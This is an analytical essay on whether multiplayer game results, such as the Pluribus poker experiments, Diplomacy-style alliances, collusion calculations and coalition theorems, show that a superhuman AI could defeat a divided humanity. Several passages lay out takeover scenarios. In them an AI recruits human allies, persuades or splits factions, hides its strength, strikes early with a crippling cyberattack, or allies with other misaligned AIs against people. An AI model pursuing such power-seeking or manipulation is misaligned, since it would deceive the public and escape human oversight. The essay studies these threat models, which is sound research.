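# What multiplayer games can and cannot show about a contest between AI and humanity

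## Two kinds of multiplayer game and the arguments built on them

A multiplayer game is a game with three or more sides whose interests differ. Examples include poker at a full table and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and bargain throughout. Chess has only two sides, so it doesn't qualify. The video game Dota 2 has two teams of five, but Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm class it as a two-player game in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) because teammates share one objective and can talk freely. Brown and Sandholm are the computer scientists who built Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker.

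Games with more than two sides bear on a question about artificial intelligence that chess can't help answer. Suppose an AI system, or a group of them, became far more capable than people and attempted a takeover, meaning that it tried to gain decisive and lasting power over humanity. It would face a couple of hundred governments, along with companies, armies and political factions, many of which distrust each other. One argument, based on poker, is that these groups would lose, since a program has already beaten tables of strong human players who were each out for themselves. Diplomacy supports the opposite argument, because players who are allowed to form alliances can gang up on whoever is ahead. Both arguments depend on how a game changes when a third side is added.

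### What a third side changes

A game is zero-sum when the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. If four friends play cards for money, any money one of them wins comes from the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Against an opponent who does that, no strategy will raise a player's average result.

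Together, the two definitions guarantee that in a two-player zero-sum game with no built-in advantage, a player who sticks to her half of an equilibrium will at least break even on average. Suppose Ann does this against Bob. Bob can't gain by leaving his half of the equilibrium, and with only two players, Ann's losses are Bob's gains, so he can't make her lose anything by leaving it either. This holds even if Bob is brilliant and knows her strategy in advance. Brown and Sandholm point out that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate a strategy of this sort. Their designers did not need to work out any particular human's weaknesses.

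If Carol joins the game, Bob still can't gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium, but he may now be able to hurt Ann. For example, he might have a move that takes ten dollars from Ann and gives it all to Carol. The definition of equilibrium allows this move because Bob ends up no richer. Bob and Carol might also change their strategies together, while the definition covers only players who deviate alone.

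The word "zero-sum" also implies much less when a game has more than two players. Two players in a zero-sum game have directly opposed interests, but with three players, two can gain together at the third's expense. A standard construction turns any two-player game, including one in which both players can do well, into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

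Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use a small example that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Three players each pick 0 or 1. If all three pick the same number, nobody gains or loses points. Otherwise the two who match get half a point each and the third loses a point. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium against two who follow the second loses a point every round, even though all three are playing equilibrium strategies.

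The newcomer does worse if the other two toss a coin before each round, out of his sight, and both play what it shows. However clever he is, he can't predict a fair coin, so whatever he plays, he will match them half the time and score 0, and miss them half the time and score −1. He averages −1/2 a round, and they average +1/4 each.

Ge and colleagues study when a player can secure at least an equal share, meaning the total payoff divided by the number of players (in a zero-sum game, an average of zero). They look at symmetric games, in which every player starts with the same prospects. With two players, an equilibrium strategy is enough to secure an equal share. With more, they prove that some games contain no strategy that does so against opponents who play fixed but differing strategies, even if those opponents choose independently, without colluding. The guarantee returns under fairly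 strict conditions: all the opponents must use the same strategy, they must not adapt too freely, and the player must study what they do.

These are worst-case results, and a program can still win without a guarantee. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, even though its methods have not been proven to reach an equilibrium with that many players, and even an equilibrium would not have guaranteed that it wouldn't lose.

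### Games that forbid alliances and games that run on them

In a game with three or more sides, a player can choose whom to help and whom to hurt, and card players and game designers have names for the ways of doing this. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their moves for joint benefit, as when two trailing players in a war game agree to attack the leader on the same turn. Collusion is forming a coalition where the rules forbid it, as when two poker players signal their cards to each other and split the winnings. Kingmaking happens when a player who cannot win decides which of the others does. For example, a player with one army left might use it to attack the rival she likes less, so that the other rival wins.

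Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?*, a discussion of board-game design, describes a "three-player problem" in conflict games, in which the two players who are behind generally team up against the one in front. Designers call this leader bashing. A player can counter it by sandbagging, which means concealing how well he is doing so that the others bash someone else.

Games differ widely in how much they let players cooperate. Poker allows almost no cooperation. Each player bets alone and may not team up, so a strong player with five opponents has five separate contests that share a pot. Negotiation games let players make, keep and break agreements during play. In Diplomacy, the best-known example, negotiation makes up most of the game.

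Many games fall in between, including empire-building video games such as Civilization. In these games, a bigger empire produces more science and more soldiers, which make it bigger still. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), describes how a person playing against the game's built-in computer opponents reaches a point where victory is inevitable and the rest of the game is a formality. Games among several human players usually go differently under the same rules. Everyone expands until the free land runs out, some early wars settle who is strong, and then players form alliances against the strongest or most aggressive. After many rounds of diplomacy, the players tend to end up in two blocs of nearly equal strength, permanently at war.

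Millidge thinks the difference arises because human players, unlike the built-in opponents, can see the snowball coming and know they have to combine to stop it. He is drawing on his own experience as a player, and he acknowledges that matches vary a great deal. If he is even roughly right, allowing alliances does little unless the other players also notice the threat in time and act on it together.

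### The argument from poker

The first argument runs as follows.

1. An AI has beaten several elite humans at once, at six-player poker.
2. So a larger number of opponents does not, by itself, protect those opponents.
3. A contest for power between an AI and a divided humanity resembles such a game in the respects that decide who wins.
4. So an AI with superhuman abilities in that contest could beat a divided humanity.

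This argument is a reconstruction. Its parts are easy to find, but no author seems to have published it in quite this form. Brown and Sandholm end their paper by remarking that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information and more than two players. They give this as a reason multiplayer poker mattered as a milestone, and they draw no conclusion about political power.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes a broader view, that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future because its far greater intelligence would make power and resources more available to it than to humans. The piece states this view in order to list the gaps in it. Someone might use the poker result to fill one of those gaps, as a case where superior play kept winning against a table full of capable rivals.

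Premise 2 seems right, but it shows only that an AI need not lose simply because there are many of us. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 3. Poker rules forbid the outnumbered player's opponents from helping each other, but no such rule binds a divided humanity. People who are divided may stay divided, but the argument then relies heavily on their failure to unite and needs a separate reason to expect it.

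### The argument from alliances

The second argument starts from the other kind of game.

1. Where players may form alliances, they tend to unite against the strongest among them.
2. A coalition can beat a leader who would beat any of its members singly, so alliances shrink the reward for being the better player.
3. World politics permits alliances.
4. So humanity would restrain an AI that tried to take over.

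A made-up example illustrates premise 2. The leader has a strength of 3, each of five rivals has a strength of 1, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can beat the rivals one at a time, but she loses if four of them join forces. Becoming somewhat better at the game mainly gives the fifth rival a reason to join them.

Millidge comes closest to stating this argument in print, but he applies it to a contest among AIs. He argues that if several highly capable systems emerge at about the same time, the first may have a small lead that lets it outcompete any single rival, but not a large enough group of them at once. He expects a fairly stable oligopoly of AIs, with no single system in control. The version above adapts his argument by making human states and institutions the coalition. This change matters because the AIs in his coalition are only slightly weaker than the leader, while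 human states and institutions may be much weaker. If the leader's strength in the example were 100 instead of 3, all five rivals together would be far too weak to defeat it. Premise 2 therefore holds only while the AI's advantage is small enough for a coalition to overcome by combining its members' strength.

Millidge says the argument holds only if the coalition has time to form. It would fail if the leading AI grew extremely fast or struck a decisive blow early, such as a cyberattack that crippled its competitors' systems. He also concedes that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly and without effort, which states and empires could not do for most of history, and they mostly play to win, whereas historical rulers cared about many things besides their relative power.

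Millidge also briefly mentions that these games are usually zero-sum, so the leader has little to offer the others in exchange for peace. In the real world, the total to be shared can grow, and rivals could agree to divide it in proportion to their strength. He is thinking of AIs dividing the universe among themselves, but by the same reasoning a leading AI could make a similar offer to a few well-placed humans.

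The main rejoinder is that the AI may be the best recruiter of allies. Building a coalition in a negotiation game takes skill, but the argument from alliances treats skill as something that the leader has and the coalition neutralizes. A player who bargains better than everyone else can promise each neighbour what that neighbour most wants, and can hide their strength until it is too late for the others to respond. They might also find a faction that has no hope of winning and would enjoy deciding who does. If an AI is superhuman at most things, it is probably superhuman at persuasion too.

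*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a version of this rejoinder. It argues that the danger depends critically on what the AI is up against. A rogue superintelligence with only humans to defeat could wait and work out a plan, for instance by turning people against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the idea that having other powerful AIs among its opponents would remedy this, because AIs whose goals conflict with each other's as well as with ours might still combine against us. It reviews two standard reasons for thinking so: very capable reasoners may come to reason alike and so be able to count on each other's cooperation, and AIs might establish trust by inspecting each other's code. It considers both plausible, but its case doesn't depend on either.

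If the rejoinder succeeds, a game with alliances could be more dangerous for the humans than poker is. In poker the AI has to outplay everyone by itself, whereas in a negotiation game it only has to belong to the winning coalition and be its strongest member once the players outside it are beaten. But people may distrust a player known to be clever, and may refuse to deal at all with one they all fear. Which effect is larger is partly an empirical question, and people have run some of the relevant experiments.

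### When a mismatch matters

Both arguments apply a result from a game to the world, and no game matches the world exactly. Listing the differences settles nothing, because a difference matters only if it affects the outcome, and its effect depends on its direction. A difference that made the result harder to achieve in the game than it would be in the world leaves the conclusion standing or even strengthens it, while one that made the result easier to achieve weakens the support for it. A game can therefore differ from the world in many ways and still count as evidence, provided that every difference that affects the outcome worked against the conclusion. If the differences work in both directions, someone has to estimate their sizes.

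In one format, for example, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional and came out ahead on average. This result supports the conclusion that five such programs, free to cooperate, would also beat a lone professional. The copies in the experiment could not intentionally collude, because the program neither knew who its opponents were nor adapted to them, but this put the programs at a disadvantage. If they could share information about their cards, they should do at least as well, since they could always ignore it and play as before.

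Whether a mismatch between a game and the real contest strengthens or weakens an argument depends on the conclusion being drawn, so it has to be worked out for each claim. The same ban on collusion, for example, affects the argument very differently when the players are five humans and one AI.

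## Six-player poker and what collusion would change

Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in stages. Over four rounds of betting, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise by any amount up to all of her chips. Before they see their cards, one player must bet the small blind and the next must bet the big blind, which is twice as large. These duties move around the table from hand to hand, so a player who folds every hand slowly goes broke.

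### How Pluribus chooses its bets

Before any match, the program played against copies of itself, without using records of human games. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. During a match, the program followed the blueprint in the first betting round and from then on searched for a better strategy for its current situation.

The program computes the blueprint using counterfactual regret minimization. For each action in each situation, it keeps a running total of "regret", which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy in use at the time. It repeats the following steps many times.

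1. Six copies of the program play out a simulated hand. At the very start, they all choose at random.
2. The program selects one copy and goes back over each decision that copy made. For every action the copy could have taken instead, it simulates the rest of the hand to see what the action would have earned. This is possible because it has the strategies of all the other copies.
3. It takes the difference between each action's earnings and the current strategy's average earnings, and adds it to that action's regret.
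4. From then on, the copy chooses actions with higher regret more often.

Suppose a copy folds, calls and raises equally often in some situation, where folding would have lost it 100 chips, calling would have lost 200 and raising would have won 300. The average is zero, so its regrets for the three actions change by −100, −200 and +300, and it will raise more often in that situation. The other copies then adjust to its raises, which makes raising less profitable, and so on.

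The early hands are close to random, so most of what the program learns from them is wrong. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave later repetitions more weight during the first part of the computation. After 100 repetitions, the first counts for 1/5,050 of the total, compared with 1/100 if all counted equally.

Hold'em has far too many situations to handle one by one. According to Facebook AI (2019), the laboratory where Brown worked, storing a regret for every decision would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. The program therefore considers only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision and treats similar hands, such as a ten-high and a nine-high straight, as identical. With these shortcuts, computing the blueprint took eight days on a single server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

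The search during play had to solve a problem that doesn't arise in chess. A chess program looks some moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. In games with hidden information, a position has no such fixed value. Suppose a program playing Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses first, in secret, and evaluates its options as if the opponent will play each one a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an estimated value of zero, so always playing rock appears as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round by playing paper.

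Pluribus handles this by looking a few moves ahead and then assuming that every player left in the hand can choose among four ways of playing the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If the program's own strategy is unbalanced, at least one of these is likely to exploit it. The program also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets reveal little about the hand it has.

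Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm explain that the known techniques for exploiting a particular opponent need too many hands of evidence and generally make the player who uses them exploitable too. In training, every copy of Pluribus bets for its own benefit, so the program is never trained against colluding players who share their winnings, and it would have no way to detect them in a match.

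### The Lemonade Stand Game

Regret minimization provably approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. There is no such proof for six-player poker, where even an equilibrium wouldn't protect a player from losing. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this weakness with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several sellers simultaneously choose spots on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. In every equilibrium the sellers are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many equilibria because rotating the whole pattern gives another one.

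Suppose the ring is marked like a clock face and has three sellers. Ann works out the equilibrium with stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and takes 12. Bob works out the one with stands at 1, 5 and 9, and takes 5. Carol works out the one with stands at 2, 6 and 10, and takes 10. Each has correctly worked out an equilibrium, but Ann and Carol are only two hours apart, while Bob has five hours of space on either side. Carol would have done better at half past eight, so the three strategies together are not an equilibrium. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' strategies form an equilibrium even if each player chose a different one.

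Regret minimization keeps some weaker guarantees with more players. In the long run, its average results in training match those of the best single fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. It also stops using any action that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Neither guarantee covers opponents who play differently from the program's own copies. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on a theoretical target and aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently.

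### The two experiments

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. The five came from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, and the line-up depended on who was available that day. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per hand), with a standard error of 25.

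In the second, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately collude. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands. They lost an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15.

The unit mbb/game stands for "milli big blinds per game", where a game is a single hand. One mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, so 48 mbb/game means winning 48 big blinds in every thousand hands. The big blind in these matches was 100 chips, so Pluribus won about five chips a hand. Facebook AI estimates that if each chip had been worth a dollar, the program would have made about $1,000 an hour, more than professionals usually expect to win from tables that include amateurs.

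A player who folded every hand would lose 250 mbb/game to the forced bets, since each player pays one small blind and one big blind every six hands. Pluribus won about a fifth of that amount.

In the first experiment, the professionals' losses had to add up to roughly what Pluribus won, so the average professional lost about 10 mbb/game. The lone professional in the second experiment lost about three times as much, as one would expect with strong opponents in every other seat. The first experiment doesn't show that Pluribus outplayed each of the 13 professionals, because luck made the individual results too noisy. One or two professionals may have been winning at a higher rate than Pluribus, at their colleagues' expense.

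### How wide the margin was

Even top professionals can lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck, so Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. When the program gets a very strong hand, for example, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of that hand's usual value from the program's winnings. Facebook AI says this reduced the number of hands needed roughly tenfold, which helps explain why the matches were so short. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Libratus, an earlier two-player program by the same researchers, played 120,000 hands against its human opponents.

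Even with the correction, the statistical margin in the first experiment is modest, and the evidence is less firm than the word "superhuman" suggests. The average of 48 mbb/game is slightly less than two standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028, which means that a program with no real advantage would do this well by luck about once in 36 attempts. They used a one-tailed test, which is reasonable when the question is only whether the program wins. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large losses, would double the p-value to about 0.056, just missing the usual 5% threshold. The conventional 95% range for the program's true win rate runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, so its advantage could be anything from negligible to very large.

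The second experiment's result is a little more secure, with a p-value of 0.014 and a range of roughly 3 to 61. Most of the evidence comes from Elias, who lost 40 mbb/game. Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20, which could easily be luck. After Brown and Sandholm submitted the final version of their paper, a third professional, Linus Loeliger, played 5,000 hands against five copies. Many consider him the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 mbb/game, with a standard error of 10, so he may well have been breaking even.

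Loeliger's result fits the theorem of Ge and colleagues about opponents who all use the same strategy. Five copies of a program with a fixed strategy nearly meet the theorem's conditions, so a human who played enough hands to study them should in principle be able to break even.

It sometimes takes people a while to find a program's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top humans at first but lost to them once the humans had more experience. In *Pluribus*, a Reddit thread from 2019, the pseudonymous writer gwern quotes a press report in which Elias recalls finding weaknesses in an early version of the poker program, which bluffed too often. The researchers then retrained it. The final version's results held steady over the 12 days of the first experiment, which suggests that the professionals found nothing to exploit. But they averaged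 fewer than 4,000 hands each, so they had little time to look for weaknesses.

Together, the experiments are decent evidence that a program can win money from several strong players at once, as long as each plays for himself. The professionals in the first experiment had strong reasons to do so.

### What the professionals had to gain

Brown and Sandholm did not tell the professionals who else was taking part. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn his habits without learning his name. According to Brown, as quoted by gwern, the professionals played online from home and knew which player was the bot. They could have singled it out, but they would have had trouble agreeing on a plan with opponents they couldn't identify.

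The prize money gave the human players no reason to collude against Pluribus. The experiment divided $50,000 among them according to performance. Five humans played in each of the 10,000 hands, so the payment averaged $1 per player per hand, with a minimum of $0.40 and a maximum of $1.60. The total was fixed, so as a group they would have collected the same $50,000 whether they beat Pluribus or lost to it.

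So the five humans at the table were competing with each other. Taking a chip from Pluribus improved a player's standing, but taking one from another human also set back a rival. Having them compete was a sensible way to get professionals to play their normal game, which is what Brown and Sandholm wanted to measure. But it makes the result much less informative about an AI takeover, where the humans would have a great deal to lose together and so would have a reason to cooperate that the card players lacked. Even so, people with such a reason often fail to act on it.

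The human players did not work together, so the program's task may have been easier than an AI's would be in a real contest with humanity. How much this weakens the argument from poker depends on how much the players could have gained by colluding.

### What the rules forbid

Tournament rules treat poker as an individual game. Players must make their own decisions and may not discuss a hand or reveal their cards during play. They also may not go easy on a friend (soft play) or lose chips to one on purpose (chip dumping). Officials can penalize or disqualify anyone who colludes.

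A rule of this kind stops agreements more easily than it stops people from helping each other. Suppose one player in a tournament has bet all her chips and two others have called. Both callers gain if she is knocked out, which is more likely if neither bets again and makes the other fold. Each can work this out alone and stop betting. The matches with Pluribus removed this motive because everyone started each hand with 10,000 chips, so nobody could be knocked out or build up the kind of lead that makes others gang up.

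Colluders can do much more. Suppose Bob and Carol have secretly agreed to split their winnings, and Ann is the third player in the hand. Bob has strong cards and Carol has weak ones. Carol would fold if she were playing for herself, but as Bob's partner she might raise, forcing Ann to put in more money or give up what she has already bet. Carol may lose chips this way, but the partners care only about their combined total.

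Partners can also share information in full view of the table. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) points out that if partners have agreed beforehand how each will act in every circumstance, one can learn something about the other's cards from an ordinary bet. The victim sees the same bet but doesn't know what the partners agreed.

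Facebook AI acknowledges that the approach may not succeed in every multiplayer setting, and notes that poker offers "limited opportunity for players to communicate and collude". It adds that existing self-play methods fail even in some very simple coordination games. The uses it suggests for the technique, such as preventing fraud, are in situations where communication and collusion are similarly limited. The argument from poker works only if the result also holds where players can readily communicate and collude.

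### What a perfect team can take from a perfect loner

Game theorists use adversarial team games to work out how much collusion helps. In these games, a coordinated team with a shared payoff plays against an opponent. In the version closest to cheating at cards, two partners play against one other player. The partners can plan together for as long as they like before the game, but once it starts they can communicate only through their moves.

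Celli and colleagues give a small example of what planning adds. Two partners and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team wins K if both partners match the opponent, and nothing otherwise. If each partner tosses her own coin, each matches half the time, so both match a quarter of the time and the team averages K/4. If they instead toss a single coin before the game and both play what it shows, they both match half the time and the team averages K/2. As in the earlier game with a hidden coin, knowing about the scheme doesn't help the opponent.

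The best plan for a team in a larger game works the same way. Before play, the partners list joint plans, each telling both of them what to do in every situation, and then pick one at random. They choose the plans and the odds to maximize the team's average winnings against an opponent who knows the whole list and responds as well as possible. The result is called a team-maxmin equilibrium with coordination device.

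*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) computes such plans for several small games, including three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two simplified forms of poker. In both, each player starts by putting one chip, called the ante, into the pot. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and can bet one more chip, and the highest card among the players who haven't folded wins. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting, with raises of two chips in the first round and four in the second.

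The table below shows the team's average winnings in chips per hand, which equal the lone player's losses. The last column averages over the three seats because players normally rotate through them. Without collusion, three equally good players who rotated seats would each average zero.

| Game | Lone player first to act | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 ranks of card | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
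| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise per round | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

No amount of skill can avoid these losses, because the lone player in the calculation already knows that the other two are colluding and plays the best possible defence. Pluribus would have neither advantage, so in the same position it would do no better, and probably worse.

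The losses from collusion vary widely. In the smallest version of Kuhn poker, colluding gains the partners nothing. With four or 12 ranks it gains them a little, but a lone player who acts last still comes out ahead, because she gains more from seeing both opponents act first than they gain from colluding.

In Leduc poker with two raises, the lone player can do little against the partners. She can always limit her loss to her one-chip ante by refusing to put in more, and perfect play reduces her average loss only to 0.88 chips, or 0.97 in the middle seat. A likely reason is that a second raise lets the partners keep raising until she has to pay heavily or fold. But this version also has fewer card ranks than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second raise.

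Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, checked several of these values with a different method. They replaced the team with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both partners can see and gives each partner an instruction for every card that partner might hold. This turns the problem into an ordinary two-player game, which they solved with methods related to the one behind Pluribus. In each poker game they tried, their answer matched that of Farina and colleagues.

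These calculations also assume perfect partners, which matters a great deal when the colluders are supposed to represent humanity. The partners share one payoff, so neither is tempted to cheat the other. They have found the best joint plan and carry it out without error. The numbers therefore measure the most that a coalition could achieve by coordinating, and real partners would get some fraction of it.

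That fraction might be large, because a team may need only a few plans to do well. In Leduc poker with three ranks and one raise, Farina and colleagues limited the team to a very short list of joint plans, each with at least one partner who never acts at random. When the lone player sat last, the team earned 63% of its best possible winnings with one plan, 84% with two, and 96% with three. A pair of human cheats could remember a list of three plans, but each plan has to cover every card and every sequence of bets, and it took a computer to find them.

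In the model, however, the partners cannot communicate during play. Colluders who secretly shared information about their cards would do at least as well as those in the table. Human groups trying to restrain an AI could presumably talk to each other, at least at first.

### From small games to real poker

The corresponding figure for six-player hold'em can't be inferred from the small games, which show no consistent trend. Adding card ranks makes collusion more valuable in Kuhn poker, but going from three ranks to four makes it less valuable in Leduc poker with one raise. Hold'em has 13 ranks, bets of almost any size and up to five colluders, and nothing in the table shows how these would together affect the value of collusion.

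We can still roughly compare the sizes of these results. Pluribus won about 19% of what a player would lose by folding every hand. In the small games, that loss is at most the one-chip ante, so the averages in the table can be read as percentages of it. Perfect colluders take about 1% or 3% in the larger versions of Kuhn poker, and 12%, 30% or 88% in Leduc. If collusion in hold'em were worth as little as it is in Kuhn poker, the ban would hardly matter, and Pluribus might beat a united table too. If it were worth as much as in the more extreme versions of Leduc, five good colluders could gain several times as much as Pluribus won. Subtracting one figure from another would be meaningless, though, because Pluribus's result comes from imperfect humans playing against an imperfect program, while the others come from perfect play.

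Calculating the answer for hold'em directly looks out of reach. Finding a team's best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as games grow. Leduc poker with three ranks and one raise has 4,500 possible endings. Farina and colleagues reached their practical limit with a dice game that has 262,080 endings, where their program ran out of its allotted six hours in two of the three seats.

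*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster approach and gives poker with colluding players as an example of the problem it addresses. The size of its representation is at most H × (b + 1)^(k + 1), where H is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of choices a player ever has, and k measures how much the partners don't know about each other's situation. Under standard assumptions, the paper shows, this bound is close to the best possible. In a card game, k grows with the number of hands a partner might hold. That number is three or four in some of the small games above but 1,326 in hold'em, which makes an exact solution infeasible because k is in the exponent.

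By 2019 a program could beat professionals at multiplayer poker when everyone played for himself. It needed about $144 worth of computation, so cost is no obstacle to building another as good. But as of 2026, theorists can solve only miniature versions of the game exactly when the opponents collude. An AI developer therefore couldn't compute a perfect defence against colluders in the full game, and colluders couldn't compute a perfect plan either.

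Neither side needs to play perfectly to win, and researchers could measure the effect of collusion by experiment instead of calculating it. Brown and Sandholm's experiments were not designed to test this, but they could be adapted with a small change. The same professionals could play Pluribus twice. The first time, each would be paid for his own results, as before. The second time, they would know each other's names, have a week to plan, and share a fund that grew with every chip they won from the program as a group. The drop in the program's winnings would show how much it had gained from the ban on collusion.

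With 10,000 hands in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 35 mbb/game, so Pluribus could lose its entire advantage of 48 mbb/game and researchers still couldn't be sure that collusion was the cause. The test would need several times as many hands. Outsiders would also have to rebuild the program first, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code to protect people who play poker for money.

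The outcome of such a match is hard to predict. Professionals already know how to squeeze an opponent between two raises, and Pluribus would not adjust however often they did it. But they would be improvising a joint strategy for a game that nobody can solve, and misread signals and badly timed raises would lose them some of what they gained by cooperating. A program that looked for signs of collusion would be harder to beat than Pluribus, although the Leduc results show that in some games the lone player loses heavily even with a perfect response to known colluders.

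The uncertainty about collusion weakens the argument from poker more than the thin statistical margin does. More hands could settle whether Pluribus beats five professionals who play for themselves, but not whether it could beat five who played as a team. Until someone shows that it could, the argument depends on humanity staying divided.

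## What a majority can secure and why it may fail to unite

Even if people would gain by uniting against an AI, they might not manage to unite, and it isn't obvious how much they could secure if they did. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor proves two theorems about how much a coalition can secure once it has formed.

### What copying guarantees

In Taylor's games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total of 1 among the players. Subtracting an equal share from everyone makes such a game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. The games are symmetric, which means that a player's share depends on what he and the others chose, not on who he is. It may also depend on a fact the players don't know, such as which of several technologies will work.

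Her first theorem is that in some of these games a majority can take nearly everything. Suppose five players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number divide the total equally. Three of them privately draw a number at random and all pick it, so their number always wins. Unless the two outsiders can discover the number, each has one chance in a hundred of guessing it, and together they average at most half of one percent of the total, whatever strategy they use.

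The second theorem covers every symmetric game of this kind. A coalition that contains at least half of the players and knows how the others will choose can secure at least half of the total on average. The same holds for two-thirds, three-quarters, four-fifths and every other fraction of the form (k − 1)/k.

Take one AI and five humans. The AI has some method for choosing its action, which may involve chance.

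1. The five humans learn the method, though they needn't know what it will produce this time.
2. Each of them runs the method separately, with his own dice, and takes the action that comes out.
3. All six players now choose in the same way, and the rules treat them alike, so their average shares must be equal.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each player averages 1/6. The humans together get 5/6.

The proof still holds when humans don't know which technology will work. If the AI knows, its method reflects that knowledge, and the humans who copy the method benefit from it too. They don't need to coordinate, since each can copy the AI independently.

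If the AI recruits one of the humans, the other four can split into two pairs, each copying the way the AI and its ally choose together. All three pairs then play identically and average a third each, so the four humans still get two-thirds. If the AI recruits a second human, the remaining three can secure only half. If it recruits a third, its side becomes the majority and in some games could take almost everything.

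Taylor points out that each copying group needs only as much coordination as the minority has. This matters because she expects a small coalition to spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for a large coalition to keep a secret like the number in the first example.

The theorem also covers players of unequal strength if we count a strong player as several ordinary ones. In the earlier example of a leader of strength 3 and five rivals of strength 1 each, the leader counts as three players out of eight. The rivals make up five-eighths, which is more than half but less than two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees them half. A leader of strength 100 would count as 100 players out of 105, and the theorem would guarantee the rivals nothing.

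This supports a modest version of the argument from alliances, in which a united majority can keep roughly its proportional share of whatever is at stake. But the AI also keeps its share, and the proof does not show that the humans could disarm it.

### A majority that loses

The guarantee rises in steps as a coalition grows, and a coalition whose size falls between two steps may get less than its proportional share. In a symmetric zero-sum game, such a coalition can even lose, as a reply to Taylor's post points out.

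Suppose five players each stake a dollar and choose red or blue. The players in the larger group lose their stakes, and those in the smaller group divide the money equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, all five keep their stakes. Ann and Bob agree that she will choose red and he will choose blue. The other three form a coalition against them and have two basic options.

- If all three choose blue, Ann is alone in red and wins four dollars. Bob loses one, so the pair gains $3 and the three lose $3.
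- If two choose blue and one chooses red, three players in blue lose a dollar each, and the two in red gain $1.50 each. Ann and Bob together gain 50 cents, and the three lose 50 cents.

Swapping the colours changes nothing. The three therefore lose at least 50 cents between them whatever they do, even if they see Ann's and Bob's choices before making their own. Two of them can copy the pair, but the third has no partner and has to crowd one of the colours. The three end up with at most $2.50 of the $5 at stake, which is exactly the half that Taylor's theorem guarantees a coalition of this size, so no stronger general guarantee is possible. In larger versions of the game, a minority can hold a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players to half of the total.

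A single AI can't exploit this problem, because every human can copy it and nobody is left over. The problem arises when the AI has allies, or when several AIs work together. The colour game is also unusual because larger numbers hurt players, whereas in most political contests they help. The game is a counterexample to the claim that a majority can always avoid losing, but it gives little reason to expect a human majority to lose in this way.

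### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applies Taylor's reasoning to the long-run future. Suppose an AI whose goals people don't share controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

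This rests on the premise that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later what to do with it.

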